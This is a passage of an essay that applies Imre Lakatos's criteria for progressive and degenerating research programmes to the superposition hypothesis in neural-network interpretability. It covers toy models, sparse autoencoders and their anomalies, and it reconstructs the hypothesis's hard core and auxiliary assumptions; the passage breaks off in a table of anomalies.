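# How the superposition research programme handled anomalous observations

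## What superposition says and how researchers look for it

The superposition hypothesis holds that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, because several properties can share a dimension. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, were discussing the idea by 2020 and gave it a mathematical form in 2022. Since 2023 they have built on it in large efforts to break language models down into parts that a person can understand. Those efforts have also produced observations that the simplest version of the hypothesis does not predict. Each time, researchers have had to decide whether the fault lay in the superposition hypothesis or in another of their assumptions.

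### Neurons with several meanings

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons has activations of 512 numbers. One can picture such an activation as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

The obvious way to study a layer is one neuron at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They could often tell what a neuron responded to, such as curves at a particular angle or dogs' heads. Other neurons responded to things with no apparent connection, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team found no sign of a subtle visual trait shared by all three. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers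 and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties of the input are called polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot examine separately. Olah and colleagues, who gave this example, guessed that polysemantic neurons arise because networks spread each property over many neurons, presumably to fit in more properties than there are neurons. They called this superposition. Two years later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage,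 Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the guess into a developed hypothesis and demonstrated the effect in very small networks.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have never agreed on exactly what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and, for their work, defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

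In their account each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, a fixed arrow w. When the feature is present with strength x, the network adds x times that arrow to the activation. The activation h is then a weighted sum over all the features:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

An arrow doesn't have to line up with a single neuron. If the arrows for citations and for Korean text both have a component along the same neuron's axis, that neuron responds to both.

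When all the arrows are at right angles, measuring how far the activation extends along a feature's arrow recovers that feature without any contribution from the others. But a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 arrows at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some arrows must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up part of any active feature whose arrow overlaps with its own, an error called interference.

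Two mathematical results suggest that a network could tolerate some overlap between the directions that represent its features. First, the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer has room for a great many directions with little overlap. Second, in the theory of compressed sensing, one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the numbers on the long list are zero. This condition is called sparsity. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as a reference to Martin Luther King is absent from most text.

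### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and a single dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the research, work it out in full. Let each feature be 1 when active and 0 when not, and let the network store both in one number:

h = x₁ − x₂

The two arrows point in opposite directions along one line. To read the features back, one uses a ReLU, a standard neural network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(h) is the reading of x₁, and ReLU(−h) is the reading of x₂.

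| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h), read as x₁ | ReLU(−h), read as x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are active. They cancel, and both look absent.

How much this failure matters depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose the features are independent and each is active on 5 per cent of inputs. Both are then active on 0.25 per cent of inputs, and at least one is active on 9.75 per cent, so the scheme fails on about 2.6 per cent of the inputs with any active feature. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, that failure rate rises to a third.

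The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and drop the other. Every appearance of the dropped feature is then an error. If p is the chance that a feature is active, dropping one costs an average squared error of p, while sharing costs 2p², because both readings are wrong whenever both features are active. At 5 per cent that is 0.05 against 0.005. Sharing is cheaper for any p below one half. (A network could also do a little better on the dropped feature by always guessing its average value. The break-even point then falls to one third.)

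Rarity would not be enough without the ReLU. When only x₂ is active, h is −1, so a reading of x₁ that is proportional to h comes out negative even though x₁ is absent. This error occurs whenever x₂ is active, even without a collision. Making both features rarer therefore shrinks the error no faster than it shrinks the signal, and the best linear reading leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, whatever p is. The ReLU sets these negative readings to zero. With it, the readings account for about 95 per cent of the variance when p is 5 per cent, and for nearly all of it as p approaches zero.

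### The toy experiment

In this example the arrows are the choice of whoever sets it up. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements unaided. Their network takes a list of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the features' arrows. The transpose of W is used to read the features' values back, and b is an adjustable offset for each feature. The researchers generated the data, so they knew what the features were. They also set the features' sparsity (how often each value was zero) and each feature's importance (how heavily errors on it counted in training).

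They began with five features of unequal importance and a network with two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, meaning always active, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows like the pair in the example above. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with the arrows arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to its neighbours' readings. A ReLU does not remove these positive errors. The trained network had a slightly negative offset, which cuts off small readings, and longer arrows, which make up for the amount the offset subtracts from the true readings.

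Twenty features in five dimensions, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, behaved in much the same way. A version of the network without the ReLU stored only the five most important features, however sparse the data was. The version with the ReLU did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions, first in opposite pairs, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

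Two effects explain the pattern. Storing another feature lowers the training error by an amount that depends on the feature's importance, but overlap with the features already stored raises it. In a network without the ReLU, the second effect always outweighs the first once the dimensions run out. The ReLU removes the error from overlap between arrows that point away from each other as long as only one feature is active, which is usually the case on sparse data. The network also switches abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension, which Elhage and colleagues compared to a phase change in physics.

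This is solid evidence that superposition occurs in some trained networks, because researchers can see and count the arrows in the toy model. It is much weaker evidence about language models, and the paper itself says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

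Polysemantic neurons, the original puzzle, are not enough to establish superposition, because they can have other causes. Suppose two features have arrows at right angles, one along each of two neurons. If both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the arrows are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

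Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition by forcing the activations to be extremely sparse, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose one on-off neuron must help predict the next word, and the input has one of four equally likely properties, each calling for a different word. If the neuron fires for one property, the average prediction loss is about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

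### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate the arrows and strengths from activations alone. Since 2023, they have usually done this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active parts.

An SAE's encoder takes an activation h and computes a long list of numbers z, one for each entry, or latent, in a learned dictionary. Most of these numbers should be zero for any given input. The decoder has a direction for each latent and adds the directions up, each weighted by its number in z, to produce a reconstruction of h. This weighted sum has the same form as the one in the superposition hypothesis, which is why SAEs are a natural tool for anyone who accepts the hypothesis.

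Training must reduce the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction while keeping the number of active latents small. The early method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in z. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps, so gradual training has no slope to follow. Barez and colleagues explain that the decoder's directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every number in z and lengthening the directions to compensate. The penalty also tends to make the latents' values smaller than they should be. A later design, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input, with k commonly set between 32 and about 150.

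The researcher also chooses the dictionary width, the number of latents, before training starts. Bricken and colleagues studied one layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. None of these widths was determined by anything known about the network.

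The researchers had also tried more powerful methods for finding a dictionary. They preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers.

Bricken and colleagues called the entries in their dictionary "features", but many later researchers call them "latents". A feature is something the network represents, whereas a latent is something the SAE learned because it helped to reconstruct activations using few latents at a time. Researchers hope that the two match, but a language model, unlike the toy model, has no list of true features to compare against. They instead test whether a short description in words predicts when a latent is active, or whether changing its value alters the network's output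 in the expected way.

Such checks can be easier to pass than they seem. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with directions frozen at random values scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own directions.

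### Four anomalies

SAEs trained on language models have produced four kinds of result that do not fit this picture well. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), although the method is based on the assumption that features are rarely active. In some models, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in a plane, whereas under the simple account each would have its own direction. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but the error levels off above zero in the fits that Shi and colleagues collect. Dictionaries of different widths also divide the same activations into different latents, so the number of features a network seems to have depends on the width the researcher chose.

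## Lakatos's criteria for progressive and degenerating programmes

An observation that conflicts with a hypothesis seldom refutes it outright, because a hypothesis seldom predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. Call the hypothesis H, the other assumptions behind the prediction A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, and the predicted observation O. A failed test then has this form:

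1. If H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are all true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. So H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are not all true.

At least one item on the list is false, but it could be any of them. For example, a latent that is active on a third of all tokens contradicts superposition only if we also assume that latents match features and that features are rarely active. Someone who wants to keep superposition can give up either assumption.

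The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, shows how easy such rescues are. In his example, a thread that should break under any weight above 1 lb holds 2 lb. A hidden magnet in the ceiling might have taken some of the load, the thread might have been stronger because it was damp, the scales might have been wrong, or the laboratory assistants might have misreported the result. The thread might even have been a "superthread", which never breaks. Each of these explanations removes the contradiction, and anyone with enough imagination can think of more.

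Philosophers often discuss the problem as the Duhem–Quine thesis, named partly after the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The weak version of the thesis holds that an experiment cannot single out one assumption for blame. The strong version adds that no rational rule exists for choosing among the possible repairs. Lakatos thought the weak version trivially true and the strong version false. He thought one could tell a good repair from a bad one by what it goes on to predict, and he set out criteria for doing so. Researchers have since applied these criteria outside physics, including to neural network models of the brain.

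### Hard core, protective belt and heuristics

Lakatos was born in Hungary in 1922 and taught at the London School of Economics until his death in 1974. He built on Karl Popper's view but disagreed with part of it. Popper held that scientists should say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory, but Lakatos thought that good scientists often don't do this.

In Lakatos's story, a physicist before Einstein's time uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. The physicist suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first. Astronomers build a larger telescope and see nothing, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. No one blames Newton's theory for these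 failures, but if any of the searches had succeeded, physicists would have celebrated the result as a triumph for the theory.

The story shows why Lakatos appraised research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the claims that scientists in the programme do not give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, these laws alone imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. A prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets, the atmosphere and the instruments. These assumptions make up the protective belt, which scientists change when a prediction fails.

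Lakatos calls the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for building and improving the belt. Newton began with a fixed, point-like sun and a single point-like planet. His own third law ruled this model out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies a size, set them spinning and let the planets pull on one another. Most of these changes were not responses to anomalous observations. Newton knew that his early models were false and roughly what would replace them, and this advance planning is a large part of what separates a research programme from a series of patches.

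The protective belt also includes the assumptions behind the measurements. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. This counted against Prout only if their chlorine was a single pure substance, which they assumed because it had passed through the accepted purifying procedures. Defenders of Prout's idea disputed such measurements for decades, and on this point they were right, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, with weights of about 35 and 37, which those procedures do not separate. Observations made through a sparse autoencoder raise the same problem, since an oddity in the dictionary may come from the network or from the autoencoder.

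### What counts as progress

Keeping the core no matter what would be stubborn, so Lakatos needed a way to tell when a programme has gone wrong. In his account, a programme makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts some fact that the previous version did not. It makes empirical progress if observation confirms some of these new predictions. A programme that does both is progressive; otherwise it is degenerating. Every revision must add a new prediction, but the predictions need only occasional confirmation.

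By this test the physicist with the straying planet makes theoretical progress at every step, because each excuse tells astronomers to look for something new. As the story first runs, there is no empirical progress at all. (When Lakatos returns to the story some thirty pages later, he says that every prediction is verified in the end, which is not how he told it.)

Lakatos's favourite real example of success is the comet whose return Edmond Halley calculated from Newton's theory, and which came back after both men were dead. His standard example of failure is Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards, and Lakatos judged that such explanations led to no new facts.

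Anomalies alone do not defeat a programme, since every programme has many. One programme supersedes another when it accounts for the other's successes and makes additional predictions, some of which are confirmed. It is less clear what scientists should do with a degenerating programme that has no rival. Some readers take Lakatos to mean that they must keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reading, because his remarks on Marxism suggest that one may drop a bad programme without having a better one.

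Lakatos's criteria depend on what counts as a novel fact, which he originally defined as one that nobody yet knew and that neither rival theories nor accepted opinion gave any reason to expect. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had already objected to giving such facts special weight, because the logical relation between a theory and a piece of evidence is the same whichever came first. Lakatos replied, in effect, that they were asking how far evidence proves a theory or makes it probable, and he thought evidence could do neither. He wanted a standard that would expose explanations made to fit the evidence, since anyone can make a theory fit facts that are already known.

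Under Lakatos's original definition, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit awkwardly did not count as progress, because the fact it explained was old. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists generally regard this as one of its great successes.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed an amendment under which a known fact can count as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Mercury's orbit qualifies because Einstein had built his theory to solve other problems. Lakatos accepted the amendment in a paper on Copernicus that he wrote with Zahar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an improvement, though one that some may find suspiciously ad hoc.

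In Zahar's version, whether a fact is novel depends on what the theory was meant to explain rather than on when the fact was discovered. Applying this criterion requires historical evidence of the theory's purpose. That purpose is easy to establish for polysemantic neurons, since Olah and colleagues suggested superposition in order to explain them. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not a novel prediction of superposition on either account of novelty.

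### Three senses of ad hoc

Scientists often dismiss a revision as ad hoc, meaning that it serves only to remove a difficulty. Lakatos distinguishes three faults that the phrase can cover and numbers them 1 to 3.

A revision is ad hoc₁ if it predicts nothing beyond what the earlier version predicted. The superthread is a pure case, because it explains why this thread did not break but predicts nothing about any other thread, since a superthread can be recognised only by the fact that it doesn't break. Changes in the meaning of words often have this fault, and Lakatos had earlier traced such changes through the history of a mathematical conjecture in *Proofs and Refutations*.

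A revision is ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions but none of them is confirmed. Lakatos's example is the 1924 physics theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, whose new predictions all failed. Scientists can detect this fault only by testing the predictions.

Lakatos also requires a revision to follow from the programme's positive heuristic. A revision that fails this test is ad hoc₃, even if its predictions succeed. Without this requirement, someone could add to Newton's laws the claim that an unknown species of moth lives in Peru, and the addition would count as progress once a collector found the moth. The enlarged theory would have predicted a new fact that observation confirmed, yet nobody would call this progress in mechanics. Lakatos classes the radiation formula that Max Planck published in 1900 as ad hoc₃. Planck disliked the formula because it seemed arbitrary, and Lakatos thought the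 dislike reasonable.

This last requirement makes the criteria considerably stricter. Lakatos calls a programme degenerating if it reaches its new facts by patching rather than by a coherent plan.

### Neptune and Mercury

Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy show how little one can learn from the form of a revision. By the 1840s Uranus was clearly departing from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. The two men's supporters quarrelled over the credit, but as Lakatos remarks, the discovery strengthened Newton's programme whoever had made it.

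Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the sun moves slowly around the sun, and the pull of the known planets accounts for most of this movement. The unexplained remainder, by the modern figure, is about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. In 1859 Le Verrier suggested that one or more unseen bodies lay between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and spent decades looking for it, especially during solar eclipses, when the sun's glare would not hide it. Several people reported sightings, but none was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the remaining movement without an extra planet.

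Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the anomalies in Uranus's orbit, and later did the same for Mercury's. Looking for an unseen body was part of the Newtonian programme, and both proposals made definite new predictions. The Vulcan hypothesis became ad hoc₂ only because the searches for the planet failed. Nobody could have known in 1859 that they would, and the success with Neptune made Vulcan seem likely.

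On Lakatos's account, astronomers could reasonably list Mercury's anomalous orbit as an unsolved problem and keep working with Newton's theory, as long as the programme was succeeding elsewhere. The orbit became strong evidence against the theory once a rival theory explained it.

Newtonians had reasons to protect their hard core beyond a decision to treat it as irrefutable. *Imre Lakatos* (Allan, 2016) discusses the philosopher Alan Musgrave's objection that some Newtonians had suggested changing the law of gravitation itself. Allan thinks the law survived because a modified version would have explained less. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as does light spreading over a growing sphere, and physicists later found the same pattern in electrical and magnetic forces. A slightly different exponent would have fitted none of this. If Allan is right, it is fair to ask the defenders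 of any hard core what they would lose by changing it. Lakatos's own account requires less justification from them, because it treats the core as irrefutable by decision.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that the criteria are either harmful or empty. If scientists must abandon every degenerating programme, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If they may stay with a degenerating programme for as long as they like, the criteria rule nothing out and give scientists no more guidance than Feyerabend's own slogan, "anything goes".

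Degenerating programmes can recover, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example embarrassing for Lakatos. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, applied the criteria to research on intelligence tests. Some researchers explained differences between groups' average scores by environment, others by heredity. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so heredity could not account for the difference, and the environmental programme took the lead.

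Lakatos answered by separating appraisal from advice. The criteria assess how a programme has done so far and do not tell anyone what to work on next. A scientist may rationally take a risk on a degenerating programme but must not deny "its poor public record". But in the same note Lakatos also gives advice, saying that journal editors should generally refuse papers from such programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. Following this advice would end many programmes as surely as telling the scientists themselves to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia regards the dilemma as still unsolved.

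The dilemma is much less of a problem when the criteria are used only to describe history. A historian can record how researchers dealt with anomalies, and whether their revisions were fruitful, without telling them to stop. The assessment applies to a particular date, and later work may overturn it. Lakatos also asked for leniency towards young programmes, some of which need decades to produce results. Superposition is young by this standard, since it has had a mathematical form only since 2022.

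Historical appraisal has another weakness, because hindsight can make almost any revision look planned. Allan notes that historians can identify a programme's core and positive heuristic only in retrospect, and that they lack clear rules for doing so. Lakatos used this freedom when he held that a historian should count electron spin as part of the programme Niels Bohr began in 1913, while admitting that Bohr may not have thought of it then. If historians can do this, hardly any successful revision would be ad hoc₃. It is safer to count a revision as part of the plan only if someone in the programme had written it down before the anomaly appeared.

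### Five questions for a revision

These criteria reduce to five appraisal questions, which one can put to any revision.

1. Which prediction failed, and which assumption did it need?
2. What did researchers revise, and was the revision available beforehand?
3. What new prediction follows?
4. Did anyone test it, and with what result?
5. Does a rival predict the same?

The second question tests for ad hoc₃, the third for ad hoc₁ and the fourth for ad hoc₂. The fourth can be answered "not yet", because an untested prediction is neither a success nor a failure. The fifth is included because a confirmed prediction does not favour a programme over a rival that made the same prediction. The answers for Le Verrier's two planets are as follows.

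| Question | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction and assumption | The calculated orbit, which assumed that astronomers knew of every body large enough to matter | The calculated orbit, on the same assumption |
| Revision, and whether available beforehand | An extra planet; yes, since Newton's plan already included the pull of other planets | One or more extra bodies; yes, for the same reason |
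| New prediction | A planet near a stated position | A planet or smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit |
| Test and result | Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 | Decades of searches found nothing |
| Same prediction from a rival | No | No; general relativity later explained the orbit without an extra body |

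## The hard core and the auxiliary assumptions of superposition

No superposition researcher has declared a hard core. Barez and colleagues list superposition among four "core hypotheses" of mechanistic interpretability, but they mean claims on which the field's methods rest, and they review evidence against these claims as well as for them. Anyone applying Lakatos's criteria therefore has to reconstruct a hard core from the published texts. It helps to look at what the different statements of the hypothesis share and which claims researchers kept when they gave up others.

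### Three statements of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". They apply the word to linear representations, which are weighted sums of feature arrows. In their toy experiment's notation, a representation is in superposition when the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. This happens when at least one arrow is a weighted sum of the others, which is always true when there are more arrows than dimensions.

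The restriction to linear representations matters because a network could also crowd features together in other ways. An appendix to the paper gives a formula for storing two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean "round down to a whole number". With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. Its first decimal digit holds a rough value of x, and the remaining digits hold y. Elhage and colleagues class this as nonlinear compression, because t changes in steps as x increases instead of in proportion to x. They doubt that networks use such codes widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, and the code would probably be hard to learn through training.

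Shi and colleagues use a different definition, which they take from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Each feature's arrow must overlap with at least one other feature's arrow, and a single decoder (one fixed procedure for reading the features back) must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. For example, two features whose arrows lie 60 degrees apart in a plane meet both conditions, since a decoder can undo the overlap exactly. Shi and colleagues recognise this and measure crowding separately, by the number of readable features per dimension.

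The third statement comes from Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Modell studies concepts with a continuous range of values, such as dates and places, whose representations may be curves or surfaces that take up several dimensions. A network represents such concepts in superposition if its activation is a sum of separate contributions:

h = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

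Here z₁ is the value of the first concept, φ₁(z₁) is its contribution, and η is the contribution of everything else in the input. The contributions must be additive, but they need not overlap, and there can be any number of them.

An invented example shows that these statements can disagree. Suppose a layer with four dimensions represents a day of the week and a month. The day sets a point on a circle in the plane of the first two dimensions, and the month sets a point on a circle in the plane of the other two:

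h = (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

The angle a is a multiple of one seventh of a turn, and b is a multiple of one twelfth. The two planes are at right angles, so changing the day does not affect the month part. On Modell's definition this is superposition, because the activation is the sum of a day part and a month part. On the other two definitions, whether it is superposition depends on what counts as a feature.

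| What counts as a feature | Number of features | More features than dimensions? | Overlapping arrows that a decoder can read back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Day" and "month", each with its own plane | 2 | No | Undefined, since neither has a single arrow |
| The four coordinates | 4 | No | No, since the arrows are at right angles |
| Each day and each month | 19 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the arrows for neighbouring days overlap heavily, by 0.62 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. A decoder can still read the day perfectly, because only one day is present at a time. It measures the activation along each day's arrow, subtracts 0.62, uses a ReLU to remove whatever is now negative, and rescales the result. The same trick works for months with a larger offset. (The best linear decoder does much worse, accounting for only a third of the variance of each day if all seven are equally common.)

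### A reconstructed core

Modell's definition suits its purpose of finding the shape of one concept's representation among many, but it would be too weak as a hard core. A network that stored three concepts in a thousand dimensions could satisfy it, whereas Olah and colleagues proposed superposition because they suspected that networks lack room. The definition in Shi and colleagues doesn't require a shortage of room either.

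A statement about what networks can do would also be too weak because the toy experiment already established it for some networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis in this form, saying that networks "are capable of representing more features than they have dimensions" if the features are sparse. Researchers still dispute whether large trained networks actually do this.

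The following version keeps the element of crowding and makes a claim about real networks:

*A layer of a trained network represents more features than it has dimensions, by adding together contributions that overlap.*

This wording leaves out two claims that researchers have abandoned while keeping superposition. The first claim is that every feature has a single direction. Sharkey and colleagues recount that an earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis included this claim, that later research refuted it, and that others then clarified the hypothesis. Modell describes curved, multidimensional representations as compatible with superposition. The second claim is the strong linear hypothesis, that all concepts are linear. Sharkey and colleagues report that it is false for some models, but Shi and colleagues point out that a claim of superposition about particular features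 requires only those features to be linear.

Sparsity could reasonably be placed in the hard core. Sharkey and colleagues make it part of the hypothesis, in which case a feature that is active on most inputs would count directly against superposition. The toy experiment is a reason to leave it out. At moderate sparsity, the most important features kept their own dimensions while the rest shared, so a layer can be in superposition even if it stores some features separately. Superposition needs many sparse features, but not every feature has to be sparse.

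The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a network with polysemantic neurons as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network in which every neuron has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues proposed much the same idea. It goes beyond the reconstructed core because it concerns how a network computes as well as what it stores.

### Five auxiliary assumptions

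The hard core alone implies nothing about what a sparse autoencoder will find, just as Newton's laws don't predict a planet's path without the positions of the planets. Shi and colleagues describe the assumptions that the method adds. It targets features that are linear, one-dimensional, sparse and contained in one layer, and it needs conditions under which training can identify them.

Linearity combines two claims, that the contributions of different features add up and that a stronger feature makes a proportionally larger contribution. The idea is older than the superposition hypothesis. Earlier research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words, found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly those for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argued that because most of a network's computation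 consists of multiplying and adding, a later layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. An SAE needs linearity in its strong form, because it can build activations only out of sums of arrows. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith has criticised a related claim, the "strong feature hypothesis". A property that the network uses would conflict with linearity if its contribution changed direction whenever some other property was present.

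The assumption that features are one-dimensional entered the programme with the toy experiment, which gives each feature one number and one direction. Each SAE latent also has one number and one direction. Elhage and colleagues discussed multidimensional features in an appendix. A feature that needs a whole plane and cannot be split into two independent features would conflict with the assumption.

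Elhage and colleagues built sparsity into their artificial data, drawing on older research into the statistics of natural images. Their case for sparsity in real text was informal. They noted that language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. SAE training imposes sparsity on the dictionary, whether or not the network's features are sparse. A feature active on a large share of tokens would conflict with the assumption, though an equally active SAE latent need not.

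The single-layer assumption arose more from practice than from argument. Researchers usually collect activations at one point in a network and train an SAE on them, and Elhage and colleagues described the task the same way. The assumption fails if a network spreads one feature over several layers or several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Sharkey and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models do both. They also describe crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but can reconstruct activations from many layers at once.

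Identifiability means that the dictionary that scores best in training consists of the network's own features. Elhage and colleagues called the search for feature directions "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though they warned that it would no longer be easy to know how many features to look for. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, reported an early test in a comment published with the toy-model paper. They generated data from sparse combinations of known features, and an SAE learned features almost identical to the real ones. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the SAEs were too small or had not trained long enough. The success on artificial data shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in language models. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues,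 which found that SAEs recover the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

Identifiability can fail even when the other four assumptions hold. Suppose two features have arrows of length 1 at right angles, and both are sometimes active at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent per feature then needs two active latents, whose values sum to 2. A wider dictionary can include a third latent that points halfway between the arrows and reconstructs the same activation alone, with a value of about 1.41. Training favours this third latent whether the researcher penalises the sum of the values or limits the number of active latents, even though the network has only two features. Two SAEs trained on the same activations would conflict with identifiability if they reconstructed them equally well with different latents.

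### The joint prediction

Put together, the core and the five assumptions form a conditional statement of the kind Duhem described. If

- the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by adding together contributions that overlap (the core),
- its activations consist entirely of linear features,
- each feature is one-dimensional,
- each feature is sparse,
- each feature is present in full within the layer, and
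- the SAE's training objective identifies the features,

then a wide enough SAE will recover one latent per feature, each latent will be active on few inputs, the reconstruction error will shrink towards zero as the dictionary widens, and the number of latents in use will settle at the number of features.

Nobody published the prediction in this form, but early researchers relied on parts of it. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried three ways of estimating the number of features in their artificial data: counting the dictionary entries that never became active, looking at the SAEs' losses, and comparing the features found by SAEs of different sizes. They hoped to use the same methods on real networks, which makes sense only if there is a definite number of features to find. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features in order to make claims about all of them, for instance that no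 feature connected with deception takes part in a certain computation. A list that changes with the dictionary's width is a poor basis for such claims.

Because the arrows overlap, an SAE's simple encoder may slightly misjudge the features' strengths even if it has every direction right, so a small remaining error would not be surprising. Nor does a low error guarantee that the SAE has found the right features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose arrows lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. When all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero. An SAE with no active latents then reconstructs the activation perfectly but misses all three features.

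Each of the four anomalies conflicts with a different part of the prediction.

| Anomaly | Part of the prediction that fails | Assumption most directly in question | What else could be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active on more than a tenth of tokens | Each latent is active on few inputs | Sparsity | Identifiability, if training created the latent |
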